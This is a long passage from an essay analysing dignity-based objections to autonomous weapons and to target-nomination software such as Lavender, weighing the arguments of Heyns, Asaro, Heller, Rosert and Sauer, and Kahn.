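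The resemblance is therefore strongest where the army has alternatives and time to consider them, as it often does when it bombs a man at home, and weakest in the middle of a battle. Soldiers have long had standing permission to fire on anyone in enemy uniform beyond a certain line, and few people compare this to a mandatory death sentence. One reason is that a soldier can still see the man he is permitted to kill and hold his fire.

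### The dignity argument applied to Lavender

*Lavender Unveiled*, an essay by Agenjo published on the law blog Opinio Juris in 2024, soon after +972 published its account, applies the dignity argument to Lavender. In language close to Heyns's, it describes such software as "bloodless" and lacking morality and mortality. Agenjo argues that Lavender depersonalises people, because it gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating and so turns them into "bits and data". He also argues that it bypasses human judgement, because the officers acted as a rubber stamp.

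If the rating itself violates dignity, it wrongs everyone who has one, on the list or not, and a careful officer could do nothing to remedy that. If the violation lies in the missing judgement, it affects the people the army attacked because of their ratings, and a careful officer would remedy it. Heyns's argument supports only the second charge, since a rating may inform a human decision just as a computer may inform a judge. Agenjo doesn't say which charge he thinks is decisive.

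The difference matters because Agenjo takes his facts from +972's investigation, which the Israeli military disputes. If the military is right, his charge of bypassed judgement has no basis, and only his charge about ratings remains. If the officers who spoke to +972 are right, the practice they described fails Heyns's test, at least for the junior operatives.

Agenjo also draws on the law on punishment, but his comparison is with life sentences that carry no prospect of review. Courts have held that these violate dignity because they leave the prisoner no room for change or hope. Applied to war, this reasoning would condemn every killing, even one that a general has agonised over for a week, because no victim has any prospect of review. The mandatory death sentence fits Lavender better, because the objection to it concerns what happens before the killing, when somebody could still have considered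 the man and decided to spare him.

Agenjo adds that Lavender's algorithms are closed to public scrutiny, and that users of such software often struggle to understand why it reached a particular result. For Heyns's argument, the officer's ignorance matters more than the public's. An officer who can't learn why a man is on the list can still ask whether a strike on his house tonight is worthwhile, but she has to take her only reason for attacking him on trust.

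### Enemies whom the law allows commanders to kill by category

The law of war poses the most serious difficulty for Heyns. A police officer may shoot to kill only when a particular person threatens somebody's life and nothing else will stop him, but a commander in wartime may attack enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, even while they sleep. Heyns acknowledges that commanders may target categories of people by status or conduct, without having to identify individuals who pose an immediate lethal threat.

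Suppose a gunner shells a barracks and kills 60 soldiers, none of whom anyone has considered individually. If dignity requires individual consideration, the gunner's side has violated the dignity of all 60, and almost every army that has used artillery has violated dignity in the same way. Otherwise, Heyns needs some other reason why a machine may not do what the gunner does.

Heyns cannot reply that software often mistakes civilians for fighters, because his argument is supposed to hold even when machines can reliably tell them apart.

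Heyns's best reply is that an attack can be lawful without being warranted. Enemy soldiers' status makes them lawful targets, but a commander must still decide whether to attack them, and whether to do it tonight, because the law of war permits him to kill them and does not oblige him to. Whoever decided to shell that barracks could have decided against it because a ceasefire was near, and he has to answer for 60 deaths because he did not. A weapon that shells every barracks it detects leaves no room for this decision, and neither does an officer who approves an attack on every confirmed fighter. The reply is consistent with Heyns's view, which requires deliberation for an attack but not for each release of force.

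This weakens the argument, however, which began from the claim that each life is irreplaceable and that each decision to kill crosses a new threshold. Now one decision covers 60 lives. It also weakens the comparison with the death penalty, because nobody would accept a judge who sentenced 60 prisoners together after considering only whether the executions would be worthwhile. Heyns can reply that war has never allowed people the individual attention that a court gives them, and that the commander at least confronts the number of dead and takes responsibility for it. That is reasonable, but the objection then depends less on whether anyone considered the individual soldier and more on whether someone decided on the attack and answers for it.

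The weaker demand still applies to the mortar commander. The strike on the farmhouse is aimed at him alone, so anyone who considers whether that attack is warranted has to consider killing him. The demand's implications are less clear when an army groups its nominations. Suppose a general receives 40 names, thinks seriously about whether to attack all 40 people in one night, and approves the operation as a whole. He has given it as much thought as the officer gave to the barracks, and it will kill fewer people.

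Heyns could reply that these are 40 attacks, not one. The soldiers in the barracks belong to a unit and share a building, so much of what counts for or against attacking one of them holds for the rest. The men on the list live in 40 different houses. One may be about to surrender and another may have stopped fighting, and the general knows of nothing they have in common except that the software listed them. If this is right, a human can deliberate about a group only when its members share the facts that bear on whether to kill them, and sharing a score above 80 is not enough.

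## Asaro: the authority to kill cannot be delegated to a machine

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that nobody in a military chain of command may pass the authority to kill to a machine. Armies give that authority to particular people, who pass parts of it down the chain. A clerk without it would have no right to order the mortar commander's death, even after reading his whole file and thinking about it all night. Asaro is a philosopher of technology who in 2009 helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for talks on banning armed autonomous systems. His article tries to give that demand a legal basis.

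### Why a more accurate machine would not help

Asaro begins with the right to life, which everyone has in war as well as in peace. Others may override it only under limited conditions, so somebody has to determine whether those conditions hold for the person who would be killed. Like Heyns, Asaro separates whether a machine could make this judgment well from whether it ought to make it at all.

Asaro doubts that any rule, however complicated, could sort everyone into civilians and combatants. His counterexample is the civilian who joins in the fighting. Under ICRC guidance, such a person becomes a lawful target only if his act is likely to harm one side's military operations or to kill or injure protected people, causes that harm directly, and aims to help one side at the other's expense. The plumber who scored 77 harms nobody directly by repairing the pump in an armed group's kitchen, but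 he might if he repairs a pump so that the group can flood a road in front of an advancing column. He makes the same phone calls in both cases, so someone has to understand what the pump is for to tell whether he is a lawful target.

Asaro needs an argument that would hold even if machines learned to make the right distinctions. He bases it on due process, which he describes as the right to question the rules and whether they suit the case, and to appeal to human reason. In his view, justice consists partly in the judgement of judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries, so a program that replaced them would end due process, however good its rulings were. Similarly, even a perfect forecast of an election could not replace the vote, because voters have a right to choose their government.

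Asaro applies this to the chain of command, in which a responsible human at each level, from the commander-in-chief down to the private, holds some authority to use force. A commander may delegate the decision about whether force is appropriate to another responsible human, but must then oversee him. He cannot delegate it to a machine, because a machine is not a responsible agent. If he tries, nobody is making the decision. Asaro concludes that states and soldiers have a duty not to give machines the authority, or even the capability, to initiate lethal force unless a human has determined in each case that it is legitimate.

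Asaro calls killings without such a determination arbitrary, and sees no way to guarantee that force is not arbitrary without human control, supervision and responsibility. The argument from due process applies even to reliable machines. If software kills the mortar commander under a sound rule, correctly applied, his death is still arbitrary, because nobody with authority found that the rule should apply to him. Testing might settle the worry about unreliable machines that the word "guarantee" suggests, but it would not supply that finding.

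Due process is an awkward basis for a rule about war, however. The mortar commander has no lawyer and no chance to dispute the evidence, whether an analyst or a program singled him out, so an autonomous weapon does not deprive him of a hearing. Asaro has to rely on the more modest claim that a person who applies the rules can notice when they fit a case badly. An analyst might learn that the commander had quarrelled with the group and gone home to farm, and she could raise this on his behalf.

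Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whose criticisms of a ban Asaro answers at length, think the moral objection ultimately rests on a principle that people either accept or reject. Asaro replies that existing law already contains the principle, because the law of war is written for humans and requires them to interpret and weigh. But lawmakers who never imagined a machine applying their rules did not thereby forbid it. Traffic laws were also written for human drivers, and some governments have since allowed driverless cars. Because Asaro wants a new treaty, he doesn't need to prove that existing law rules machines out, but he does need the moral claim that people are entitled to have a human apply the rules to them.

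Asaro says little about dignity in 2012. The campaign group Article 36 reports in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* that, at a later meeting of states, he counted dignity among the shared values that underlie all humanitarian and human rights law and should underlie new law on autonomous weapons. For Asaro, dignity helps to explain why killing needs human authority, but the wrong occurs when someone who holds that authority lets a machine exercise it.

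### Target or engage, select and initiate

It is not clear whether the task that cannot be delegated is choosing whom to kill or carrying out the attack. The report of a 2014 ICRC expert meeting at which Asaro spoke records the view that "killing capacity" cannot pass to a machine and that the decision to take a life must remain with humans, as if these were the same thing. Asaro's definitions are similarly ambiguous.

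Asaro bases his definition of an autonomous system on the Air Force's kill chain. He writes that a system counts as autonomous if it automates "either the target or the engage steps" independently of direct human control. His next sentence requires that the system can do both, "selecting targets and initiating the use of potentially lethal force", with no human deliberately considering the particular case. He joins the two sentences with "thus", but they classify the strikes on the mortar commander differently.

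| Arrangement | Autonomous if the test is "target or engage" | Autonomous if the test is "select and initiate" |
|---|---|---|
| Human chooses, human kills | No | No |
| Machine chooses, human kills | Yes | No |
| Human chooses, machine kills | Yes | No |
| Machine chooses, machine kills | Yes | Yes |

If the definition uses "or", software that nominates the commander as a target is part of an autonomous weapon system, and Asaro's ban would cover it even though an officer approves the strike and a pilot releases the bomb. If the definition uses "and", the ban would not cover the software, because it doesn't initiate anything.

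The table is right if by "target" Asaro means picking someone out, as "selecting targets" suggests. But the Air Force's target step also includes the legal checks and the approval, so if software automated the whole step, an officer would have nothing left to approve. If Asaro means the whole step, even the "or" test allows an army to use software to nominate people, as long as a human carries out the checks and gives the approval.

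The "or" test fits the rest of the article only under this meaning, because Asaro recommends that armies use machines to help tell combatants from civilians, and he would hardly recommend a use he wants to ban. The "and" test is too narrow. An army could escape it by having a soldier press a button for every name the software produced, and Asaro plainly objects to that.

A page earlier, Asaro gives a better definition of an autonomous weapon system as any automated system that can initiate lethal force without the "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" of a human operator, controller or supervisor. Under this definition, it does not matter who or what first picked out the target. Software may nominate the mortar commander, provided that an officer then makes a decision about him in particular, knows that she is making it, and thinks it through. If she listens for a male voice for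 20 seconds and approves, her decision is specific and conscious but hardly deliberate. Whether the ban covers the software can therefore vary between headquarters, depending on how officers make the decision.

### A weapon with its parts in different places

Asaro explains in a footnote why he writes of weapon systems rather than weapons. A computer almost anywhere in the world could receive information from a surveillance drone and use it to initiate and direct a strike by a guided weapon in a third place. If no human intervenes or supervises, the drone, the computer and the weapon together make up an autonomous weapon system, even if only communications links connect them. Asaro thus anticipates the kind of answer an army might give, that software which only ranks people cannot be a weapon. The Israeli military, for instance, calls Lavender a database.

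Inspecting each part separately would therefore miss the problem, because the drone may be unarmed, the computer cannot hurt anyone by itself, and the weapon may be a missile that armies have used for years. Asaro adds that states should conduct a new legal review when they connect an approved weapon to automated targeting, because they must review new methods of warfare as well as new weapons.

Asaro's example has no human between the drone and the missile, whereas the strike on the nominated commander involves both an officer who approves it and a pilot who releases the bomb. The pilot receives a location and a time, and may know nothing about who is in the farmhouse. Unless he has the means to look and permission to turn back, the air force could replace him with an autopilot without removing any judgement about the commander. On Asaro's definition, the officer's decision keeps this arrangement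 from being an autonomous weapon system, but only if she makes one rather than passing on every name. Asaro is mainly concerned with who determines that an attack is legitimate, although the phrase "initiate lethal force" can sound like an objection to machines pulling triggers.

### Advice, and a list on a screen

Asaro answers people who expect machines to outperform soldiers by proposing that armies use those machines as advisers. If software could tell civilians from combatants better than any human, it should help soldiers do so. If it could find the course of action that would kill the fewest civilians, a human could consider its proposal and choose whether to attack. He wants a human to review the output of any automated process, however good, before it leads to lethal force.

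Asaro also warns that it would be easy to put "a poorly trained person in front of a screen", stream a list of designated targets past him, and require him to verify each one and press a button. Such a person may be no better than an automaton if he is forced to work quickly, without relevant information or under extreme stress. Schwarz and Renic, two critics of autonomous weapons, mention a rate of up to 80 approvals an hour with American targeting software, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

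The adviser and the streamed list could run on identical software, but the person who approves is in a different position in each case. Asaro sets out what that person needs to make a legitimate decision. His conditions, applied to the officer who receives the mortar commander's nomination, are as follows.

1. She has enough time to deliberate. Reading the call records and watching the drone footage might take an hour. If 300 nominations arrive each day and officers work eight-hour shifts, the army needs 38 of them.
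2. She has suitable training. She has to recognise how a mortar team moves, and also to understand the software. A score of 83 out of 100 does not mean that the man is 83 per cent likely to be a fighter.
3. She is well informed. A screen that shows a name, a score and an address gives her nothing to test the score against. She needs the evidence behind it, and any evidence that points the other way.
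4. She is accountable for the result. A record has to show that she approved this strike and on what grounds, and someone has to be willing to ask her about it.

The army meets or breaks most of these conditions before the commander's name appears. Asaro therefore blames the people who design and use such systems. He observes that we are less inclined to hold someone responsible for a decision made in haste or ignorance, so it is irresponsible to build a system that makes such decisions likely. He also rejects the defence that a hurried human does no worse than a machine, because an army that has reduced its officers to that level should not be judged by a lower standard.

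An officer under orders to approve a strike on every confirmed fighter can meet all four conditions without having any say in the outcome. Asaro therefore needs to add the power to refuse, and he does so elsewhere when he asks for "discretionary control" and for human involvement in whether force "will actually be used". He would also be warier than Heyns of an officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds because she has spent a month under the target's mortar fire. She has thought about him, but Asaro counts extreme stress among the things that can ruin a decision.

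Asaro's principle also protects people whom nobody selected as targets. He asks that a human make an informed decision about the lives at stake in "each and every use of force", including those of the civilians in the house. He says the values of their lives and of the military objective are not fixed, so somebody has to weigh them each time. +972's sources described a standing allowance of civilian deaths for each junior operative, which fails this test as clearly as an unread nomination does.

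Because Asaro applies the demand to each use of force, he also avoids some of Heyns's difficulty with the shelled barracks. One considered decision can cover 60 soldiers if it takes account of their lives. But this means that Asaro, too, gives up the idea that each victim must receive separate attention.

### Do machines decide anything?

Asaro, like most critics, writes of machines making decisions. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that machines make none. He thinks critics who talk this way are treating a device as a person. An autonomous weapon executes targeting rules that humans gave it. Under one rule he quotes, the weapon aims and fires if the camera image matches an image in its database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching. When a weapon kills someone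 under this rule, the human who determined what kinds of people and objects it would attack has decided to kill.

This casts doubt on the idea of delegation. Heller cites the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, who says that if the weapon has not decided to kill, it makes no sense to say that its operator delegated that decision to it.

Asaro can accept most of this. In a note on terminology, he says that such systems follow almost entirely fixed and deterministic instructions, apart from their dependence on unpredictable sensor data. Suppose a judge sets a prisoner's sentence by tossing a coin. The only decision made is the judge's decision to toss it. The prisoner still has a complaint, because the judge had a duty to consider his case and did not. A targeting rule is not random like a coin toss, but the prisoner would have much the same complaint if the judge had sentenced him by his height. Delegation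 in this sense means failing to make a decision that one has a duty to make, whether or not the coin or the machine makes it instead.

Heller would deny that the commander has failed in any such duty. He accepts that a human who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a class of targets rather than particular ones, but he says armies have long done this without ethical objection. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine was laid in deep water during the Cold War to fire a torpedo at any Soviet submarine whose sound it recognised. In barrage fire, gunners shell an area without aiming at a specific target, and in "reconnaissance by fire" soldiers shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.

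The examples differ in how much they prove. A helicopter crew launches the Mark 46 after a sonar contact, so the crew has reason to think an enemy submarine is there at that moment. Gunners choose which area to fire on and when. In both cases someone has considered this particular use of force, as Asaro requires, even if nobody knows who will die. The CAPTOR mine is much closer to an autonomous weapon, because those who laid it could not know what would pass or when. Asaro already lists mines among the precursors of the systems he wants to ban, so he could extend his objection to the CAPTOR.

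Schwarz and Renic reply to Heller in the Harvard National Security Journal that critics need not believe machines decide as humans do, because their objection is to a machine taking over a role that used to depend on human judgement. Schwarz and Renic also doubt that programming a system whose actions nobody can predict exactly is the same as deciding to kill at the moment of killing. A soldier who fires on a suspected position does not know whom he will hit, but he understands what it means to hit someone and can take responsibility for it.

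Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that they never explain why a human's understanding of death should make war less violent. He would permit an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it complied with the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. This is a fair reply to the claim that human soldiers are kinder, but it does not answer the dignity objection, because someone can hold that the mortar commander had a claim to a human decision without believing that human decisions save lives. Heller concedes in the earlier article that nobody can rebut such a position, only accept or reject its premises. He expects most people to abandon it if machines would kill fewer civilians.

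The 2025 article also discusses recommendation systems. Marta Bo, a legal scholar who had also replied to Heller, warned that such software can hamper its users' autonomy by shaping their choices, and gave Lavender and Gospel as examples. Heller agrees that these two are a significant cause for concern. But he says "enable" is a better word than "hamper" if software helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately, and that only evidence can show which word fits. He adds that people sometimes reject sound recommendations for no good reason. He concludes that we want humans in the loop when we cannot trust the machine, but not when we can.

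If he is right about this, using accurate machines only as advisers wastes some of their accuracy, and how much depends on the procedure. Suppose an attack requires both a nomination from the software and an officer's approval. An officer who rejects a sound nomination leaves a fighter alive, which may lead to more deaths later, but she cannot order an attack that the software would have ruled out. Asaro can therefore keep the human decision and most of the protection for civilians that Heller hopes to get from machines, although forces would miss some targets and attack more slowly.

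### Weapons that cannot feel what they do

Michael Haiden's essay for Closer to Truth traces the dignity objection to consciousness. Unlike Heller, Haiden says that autonomous weapons make their own choices, including some that no operator foresaw. He can imagine one that deliberates in complex ways about how to preserve life and takes risks that a frightened soldier would not take to avoid killing. It still could not feel the weight of a death or appreciate that the man in front of it has his own point of view. If the objection rests on consciousness, it does not matter whether Heller is right, since a weapon that merely executes rules is no more conscious than one that decides.

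Haiden does not think, however, that a machine's lack of consciousness is enough to make killing by it a violation of dignity. He thinks the most promising argument that it is enough is that sending such a machine to kill someone expresses disrespect. He compares this to a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. The pianist has grounds to feel slighted, but he might be pleased if the critic is widely read and the review helps his career. Haiden concludes that what the act expresses depends on which aspect of it people focus on, so killing by a non-conscious machine does not necessarily violate dignity.

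His comparison suggests why a recommendation system might be different. If the newspaper used software to pick which concerts to cover, then sent a critic who loved music, the pianist would have little to complain about. The slight comes from who listens and judges, and an officer who studies the mortar commander's file is like that critic.

Haiden also distinguishes choosing a death from contributing to one. If a screening program rejects a desperate job applicant who then takes his own life, the program decided whether to employ him, not whether he should live. The score of 83 could be defended in the same way, since it rates the commander's likeness to known fighters, but this defence fails once officers approve everyone above 80, because the army is then using the rating to decide who dies.

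### If the machine is only an instrument

If Heller is right that machines don't make decisions, then the claim that a machine must not choose whom to kill, taken literally, forbids something that never happens. Critics can avoid attributing a mind to the machine by objecting instead that no human chose the particular person killed. Heller agrees that this is usually true of autonomous weapons, but he denies that it matters.

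Heller attributes the decision to kill to the human who determines which kinds of individuals the machine will attack. This also applies to an army that approves every nomination. Whoever set the threshold at 80 decided to kill the mortar commander. If an officer lowers it to 75 and the army bombs the plumber, that officer has decided to kill a man he has never heard of. An advantage of this view is that neither officer can blame the software. It is less convincing when machine learning produced the formula, because people supplied only examples and a threshold, and the training program determined which kinds of individuals to attack.

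Heller's view more seriously weakens the claim that a machine must not carry out the killing. If an uncrewed aircraft is only an instrument of the people who sent it, they killed the commander with it, much as a pilot kills him with a bomb. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why it matters much morally whether an autonomous weapon or a human combatant does the killing. Someone who objects to machine selection can at least say that no human chose this man. If an analyst has studied the evidence and chosen him, a critic has to find a different objection to letting software release the bomb.

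## Rosert and Sauer: people reduced to data points

Heyns and Asaro both judge a killing by what a human did before it. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer add an objection to how the machine represents the person it kills. They write that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to "a data point in an automated killing machinery" with no conception of what it means to take a life. Software that proposes people as targets also turns them into data, so this objection may hold even when a careful officer approves the strike.

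Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer study international security in Germany, and Sauer belongs to the committee for robot arms control that Asaro helped found. They want a ban, and they wrote the article partly to advise other campaigners on which argument to lead with.

### Why they put dignity first

The campaign against autonomous weapons took its leading argument, the danger to civilians, from the campaigns that won treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those campaigns had attacked both weapons as indiscriminate because they killed civilians as readily as soldiers. Rosert and Sauer share the worry about civilians. They think civilian status depends too much on context for anyone to put it into software, whether programmers write the rules or machine learning derives them. But they would lead with dignity, for two reasons.

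One problem with the argument about civilians is that it no longer holds if machines learn to tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer consider this unlikely but possible, and opponents of a ban already raise the possibility, which draws campaigners into disputes about machines that nobody has built. The argument also invites compromises short of a ban. A government could offer to use autonomous weapons only on the high seas, or only in zones where it expects no civilians, and critics who had spoken only of civilians would have little to say against it.

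The other reason concerns combatants. An argument about civilians can protect the plumber who scored 77, but it implies that armies may freely use autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers such as the mortar commander. Rosert and Sauer hold that the commander has dignity too. They complain that even writers who invoke dignity tend to attach it to civilians, or to soldiers who are surrendering or can no longer fight. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, a review of the legal debate, agrees with them about soldiers. She reasons that if dignity is a worth every human being has, soldiers have it, and that a soldier who faces a machine is the more vulnerable party.

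If Sharkey is right to doubt that machines will ever tell civilians from combatants as well as people do, the argument will always apply. But it still gives the mortar commander no grounds for complaint, so Sharkey's forecast answers only one of the two reasons.

Rosert and Sauer are also wary of turning dignity into a legal argument too quickly. Campaigners often rely on the Martens Clause in the law of war, which appeals to the "laws of humanity" and the public conscience. Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires, and Rosert and Sauer fear that invoking it will only start another legal dispute. They think the moral claim should come first and can justify new law afterwards. In reply to the complaint that this sets morality against law, they say that the two are closely intertwined and that they favour using every valid argument.

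### Three accounts of the wrong

The article gives three accounts of what is wrong with killing by machine without distinguishing them: people hand the decision to kill to an algorithm, the victim is reduced to a data point, and society escapes the moral burden of the killing. All three apply to an autonomous weapon, but they give different results for the mortar commander if software nominates him as a target, an officer approves and a pilot releases the bomb.

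If the dignity objection concerns the decision, it requires at a minimum that humans always decide who lives and dies on the battlefield. The strike meets this requirement if the officer really decided on it. Rosert and Sauer quote a later essay in which Asaro says that deaths without an "intentional and meaningful decision" are arbitrary, but unlike him they do not say what such a decision takes. In a note, they leave it to other work to explain how armies can keep meaningful human control and how others can verify it. Their account gives little help with cases between an officer who studies the file, who clearly meets the requirement, and one who lets every name through, who clearly does not.

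The moral cost account is about the society that does the killing. Rosert and Sauer observe that modern wars, especially those of democracies, already place little financial or political burden on the public. If machines also do the killing, no soldier has to live with responsibility for it, and a society that no longer concerns itself with killing may lose touch with its humanitarian norms. They say this effect on society matters even more than what happens to the victim.

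When software nominates a target, the moral burden remains, since an officer and a pilot both took part and either may be troubled by it. But the burden can be much lighter, as one of +972's sources found with Lavender. Suppose a unit's analysts used to spend a week on each target, and with software the same staff approve 300 names a day. Somebody must now answer for more deaths, but each weighs less on the person who signed. This account therefore holds only as a matter of degree.

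Soldiers' distress is also an odd basis for an objection about the victim's dignity. The mortar commander is no better off if his killers are distressed, and an army that could spare its soldiers that distress would normally have a duty to do so. Rosert and Sauer can reply that they want somebody to bear responsibility, and that distress is only a sign of it. But their claim that societies will otherwise lose touch with humanitarian norms is a prediction, and they support it mainly by citing how detached democracies already are from their wars.

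Human approval weakens the claim about data the least. Software turned the commander into a list of features and a score before any officer saw his name, and nothing an officer does afterwards can change that.

### What it takes to reduce someone to data

Rosert and Sauer claim both that the victim is only data to the machine and that the machine has no conception of taking a life. When software nominates the commander as a target, he is only data to the software, but the officer and the pilot know what killing is. Whether this wrongs him depends on how much weight to give the second claim. If the wrong requires both, a careful officer prevents it, and the claim about data adds little to the demand for a human decision.

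If being scored is enough to wrong a person, then everyone the formula scored was wronged. Agenjo's charge against Lavender's ratings implies the same. This is hard to believe, because one can describe a person with data without reducing him to it. A hospital that records a patient's blood pressure still treats him as a person. Even in the strike that involves no software, the analyst knows the mortar commander only from surveillance data.

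However, she uses the data to learn that he commands a mortar team, and the army attacks him because he does. The formula shows only that he resembles people analysts had labelled as fighters. His calls to two known fighters and his movements at night raise his score, but neither is a reason to kill anyone.

This suggests a version of the claim that is easier to defend, though Rosert and Sauer do not state it. An army reduces a man to a data point when it kills him for matching a pattern before anyone has established a fact about him that would justify killing him. On this version, the officer wrongs the commander if she approves killing him because he scored 83, but not if she checks the evidence and finds that he commands a mortar team. This test is less demanding than Heyns's, since an officer who approves killing every confirmed fighter because those are her orders would pass it but fail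 his.

Perišić reports that Thompson Chengeta, like Johnson and Axinn, likens autonomous weapons to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way. The comparison fits this version of the objection well. An army that approves every name above the threshold has built much the same device, even though a person signs off on each name.

Rosert and Sauer also consider the objection that it makes no difference whether a human or a machine kills you, because "when you are dead, you are dead". They answer that it matters to the person dying, since the machine denies him the right to be recognised as human in death. The mortar commander is asleep and never learns how the army found him, so it can't matter to him because of anything he feels. Perišić supports them in part by pointing out that the law also protects dignity after death. People who rob or mutilate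 a corpse wrong someone who will never know. This is a good reply to the idea that only the outcome counts, but it does not show that scoring a living man is the same kind of wrong.

### From weapons to loans and welfare

Campaigners have broadened the idea well beyond weapons. *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), written by Catherine Connolly for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, defines digital dehumanisation as a process "whereby humans are reduced to data", which is then used to make decisions or take actions that harm them. Connolly says this process deprives people of dignity and removes or replaces human involvement or responsibility.

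The paper's examples come mostly from civilian life. An algorithm gives students unfair grades. A bank's software refuses someone a mortgage because of where she lives, and a welfare office's software wrongly flags a claimant for fraud. Police arrest the wrong man because a program matched his face to somebody else's. Autonomous weapons are at the severe end of the same scale. A face-recognition program measures the distance between a person's eyes, while a weapon's sensors might measure a person's weight, heat or movement. In each case, software compares the measurements with a stored pattern, and a match leads to someone being harmed.

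A recommendation system easily fits the definition because it reduces people to data that an army uses to decide whom to attack. It belongs near the severe end of the scale, just short of the weapon that needs no approval. It is less clear whether the definition covers cases where an officer thinks hard before approving an attack, because it also mentions removing or replacing human involvement, and she is still involved.

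This breadth helps campaigners who are worried about systems like Lavender, which an objection limited to autonomous weapons would miss. It also makes it harder to say what is special about an autonomous weapon. An ordinary bomb also kills people, and the bank's software also works from data about them. An autonomous weapon differs from both because it combines data with killing, but software that nominates people for bombing shares that combination.

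Stop Killer Robots accept that turning information about people into data, and automating decisions with it, is "not always problematic", and say only that it raises the risk of dehumanising people. This is sensible, since a hospital may use a score to decide which patient needs a scan first. But then reducing people to data is not wrong in itself, and something else has to explain why it is wrong in a weapon.

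### People who kill by profile

Humans have also killed people for matching a pattern, without using autonomous weapons. In signature strikes in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, American drone crews did not know the names of the people they attacked. They attacked them because their behaviour matched a pattern, or signature, that analysts associated with militants. Armed men driving in convoy towards a suspected training camp, for example, might match a signature. People defined the signatures, watched the targets on video, approved the attacks and fired the missiles.

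If an autonomous weapon wrongs its victim by treating him as a match to a profile, the drone crew seems to have wronged these men in the same way. Rosert and Sauer do not discuss signature strikes, but they could answer in two ways. They could consistently condemn signature strikes too, but their objection would then be to a way of choosing targets that people used before machines did. Or they could say that the drone crew understood what it means to take a life. That would separate signature strikes from autonomous weapons, but it would also excuse the officer who approves a nomination, since she understands this just as well.

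The defensible version of the data-point claim gives a more useful answer. A signature strike is wrong if the crew knows only that the men match the signature, and acceptable on this score if the crew confirms that they are fighters, for example by watching them fire on a village. By this standard, some signature strikes were as bad as a strike on an unchecked nomination. Software can still make matters worse. People can state a signature such as "armed men in a convoy" and dispute it, perhaps by pointing out that civilians in the area also carry rifles. When machine learning produces the signature, even its users may be unable to say what it is.

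Soldiers who fire at an enemy uniform also act on a profile. But a man wears a uniform to show which side he fights for, and belonging to that side's forces makes him a lawful target. Changing phones every few months is only correlated with being a combatant, and nobody does it to declare himself one.

This distinction creates a difficulty for Rosert and Sauer. An autonomous weapon that could reliably recognise uniforms would attack people because of the right fact, so the defensible version of their claim would not rule it out. Yet they hold that such a weapon is unacceptable under any circumstances. To defend that position, they would have to return to the complaint that no human decided.

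### A property found in all and only autonomous weapons

Kahn turns this kind of difficulty into a general challenge. He thinks anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons because they violate dignity should be able to name a property, *P*, that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. He says that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on one.

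Reducing people to data points is a natural candidate, but it fails each part of the test.

- **Some autonomous weapons do not have it.** Rosert and Sauer themselves give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and attacks radar transmitters without human supervision. It works from radar signals and contains no data about the crew, who may die in the attack.
- **Other things do have it.** Software that nominates people for human approval reduces them to data, and so does software that grades students or turns down mortgages. Signature strikes did much the same with very little software.
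- **It does not always violate dignity.** The hospital's score for urgent scans reduces a patient to data as thoroughly as a rating of militants does, and it may save her life.

Rosert and Sauer could narrow the property to turning people into data and killing them on that basis without a human decision. This would exclude the bank, the hospital and the careful officer. But the objection would then rest almost entirely on the absence of a human decision, and it would be just as strong without any mention of data. As an argument for banning autonomous weapons, the claim about data is therefore either too broad or unnecessary. It is much more useful for restricting recommendation systems.

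Kahn's test is stricter than most lawmakers would accept. The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel landmines partly because they kill civilians indiscriminately, although an army can also shell a town indiscriminately with ordinary guns. Lawmakers can ban one of the worst examples of a wider wrong without banning the rest. Rosert and Sauer can therefore concede that other things reduce people to data, and argue that a weapon which then kills them deserves a ban more than the others do. But they cannot use the claim to condemn autonomous weapons and assume that nominations are acceptable. Their article does not discuss software that supports human decisions.

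Sharkey reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. She accepts that autonomous weapons are against human dignity but says they are "not unique in this respect", since other weapons cause terrible suffering and leaving old people entirely to the care of robots may also violate dignity. She therefore advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. She also shows that a promise to respect dignity may not make clear what it forbids. After scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Sharkey notes that this could rule out all military research, any use of AI to replace human control, or only weapons that break the law of war.

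In her post for the ICRC, Pop goes further and advises people to stop using the concept of dignity in this debate until they agree on what it means and state their assumptions, which is nearly the opposite of putting dignity first. Rosert and Sauer answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that the law of war already depends on vague concepts, including "civilian", proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address Pop's main complaint, which is that nobody has explained why an autonomous weapon violates dignity when a missile does not. The claim about data does offer an explanation, because an autonomous weapon selects its victim by a profile, while a missile aimed by a pilot contains none. But the same explanation also covers software that only nominates targets.

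### When dignity might favour the machine

Kahn also argues that dignity sometimes counts in favour of autonomous weapons. He imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has autonomous weapons that tell civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to send the weapons, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent mass assaults on the dignity of civilians.

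Kahn is willing to grant that killing by machine expresses contempt for combatants. Many people would see nothing wrong with a university sending a robot to kill the vermin in a derelict building, but they balk at treating human beings the same way. In response, Kahn ranks violations of dignity, giving priority to "basic" dignity. Torture and enslavement violate basic dignity because they damage a person's ability to direct his own life, and Kahn puts failing to protect civilians as well as one can in the same class. Contempt for combatants violates only "non-basic" dignity because it does no such damage by itself.

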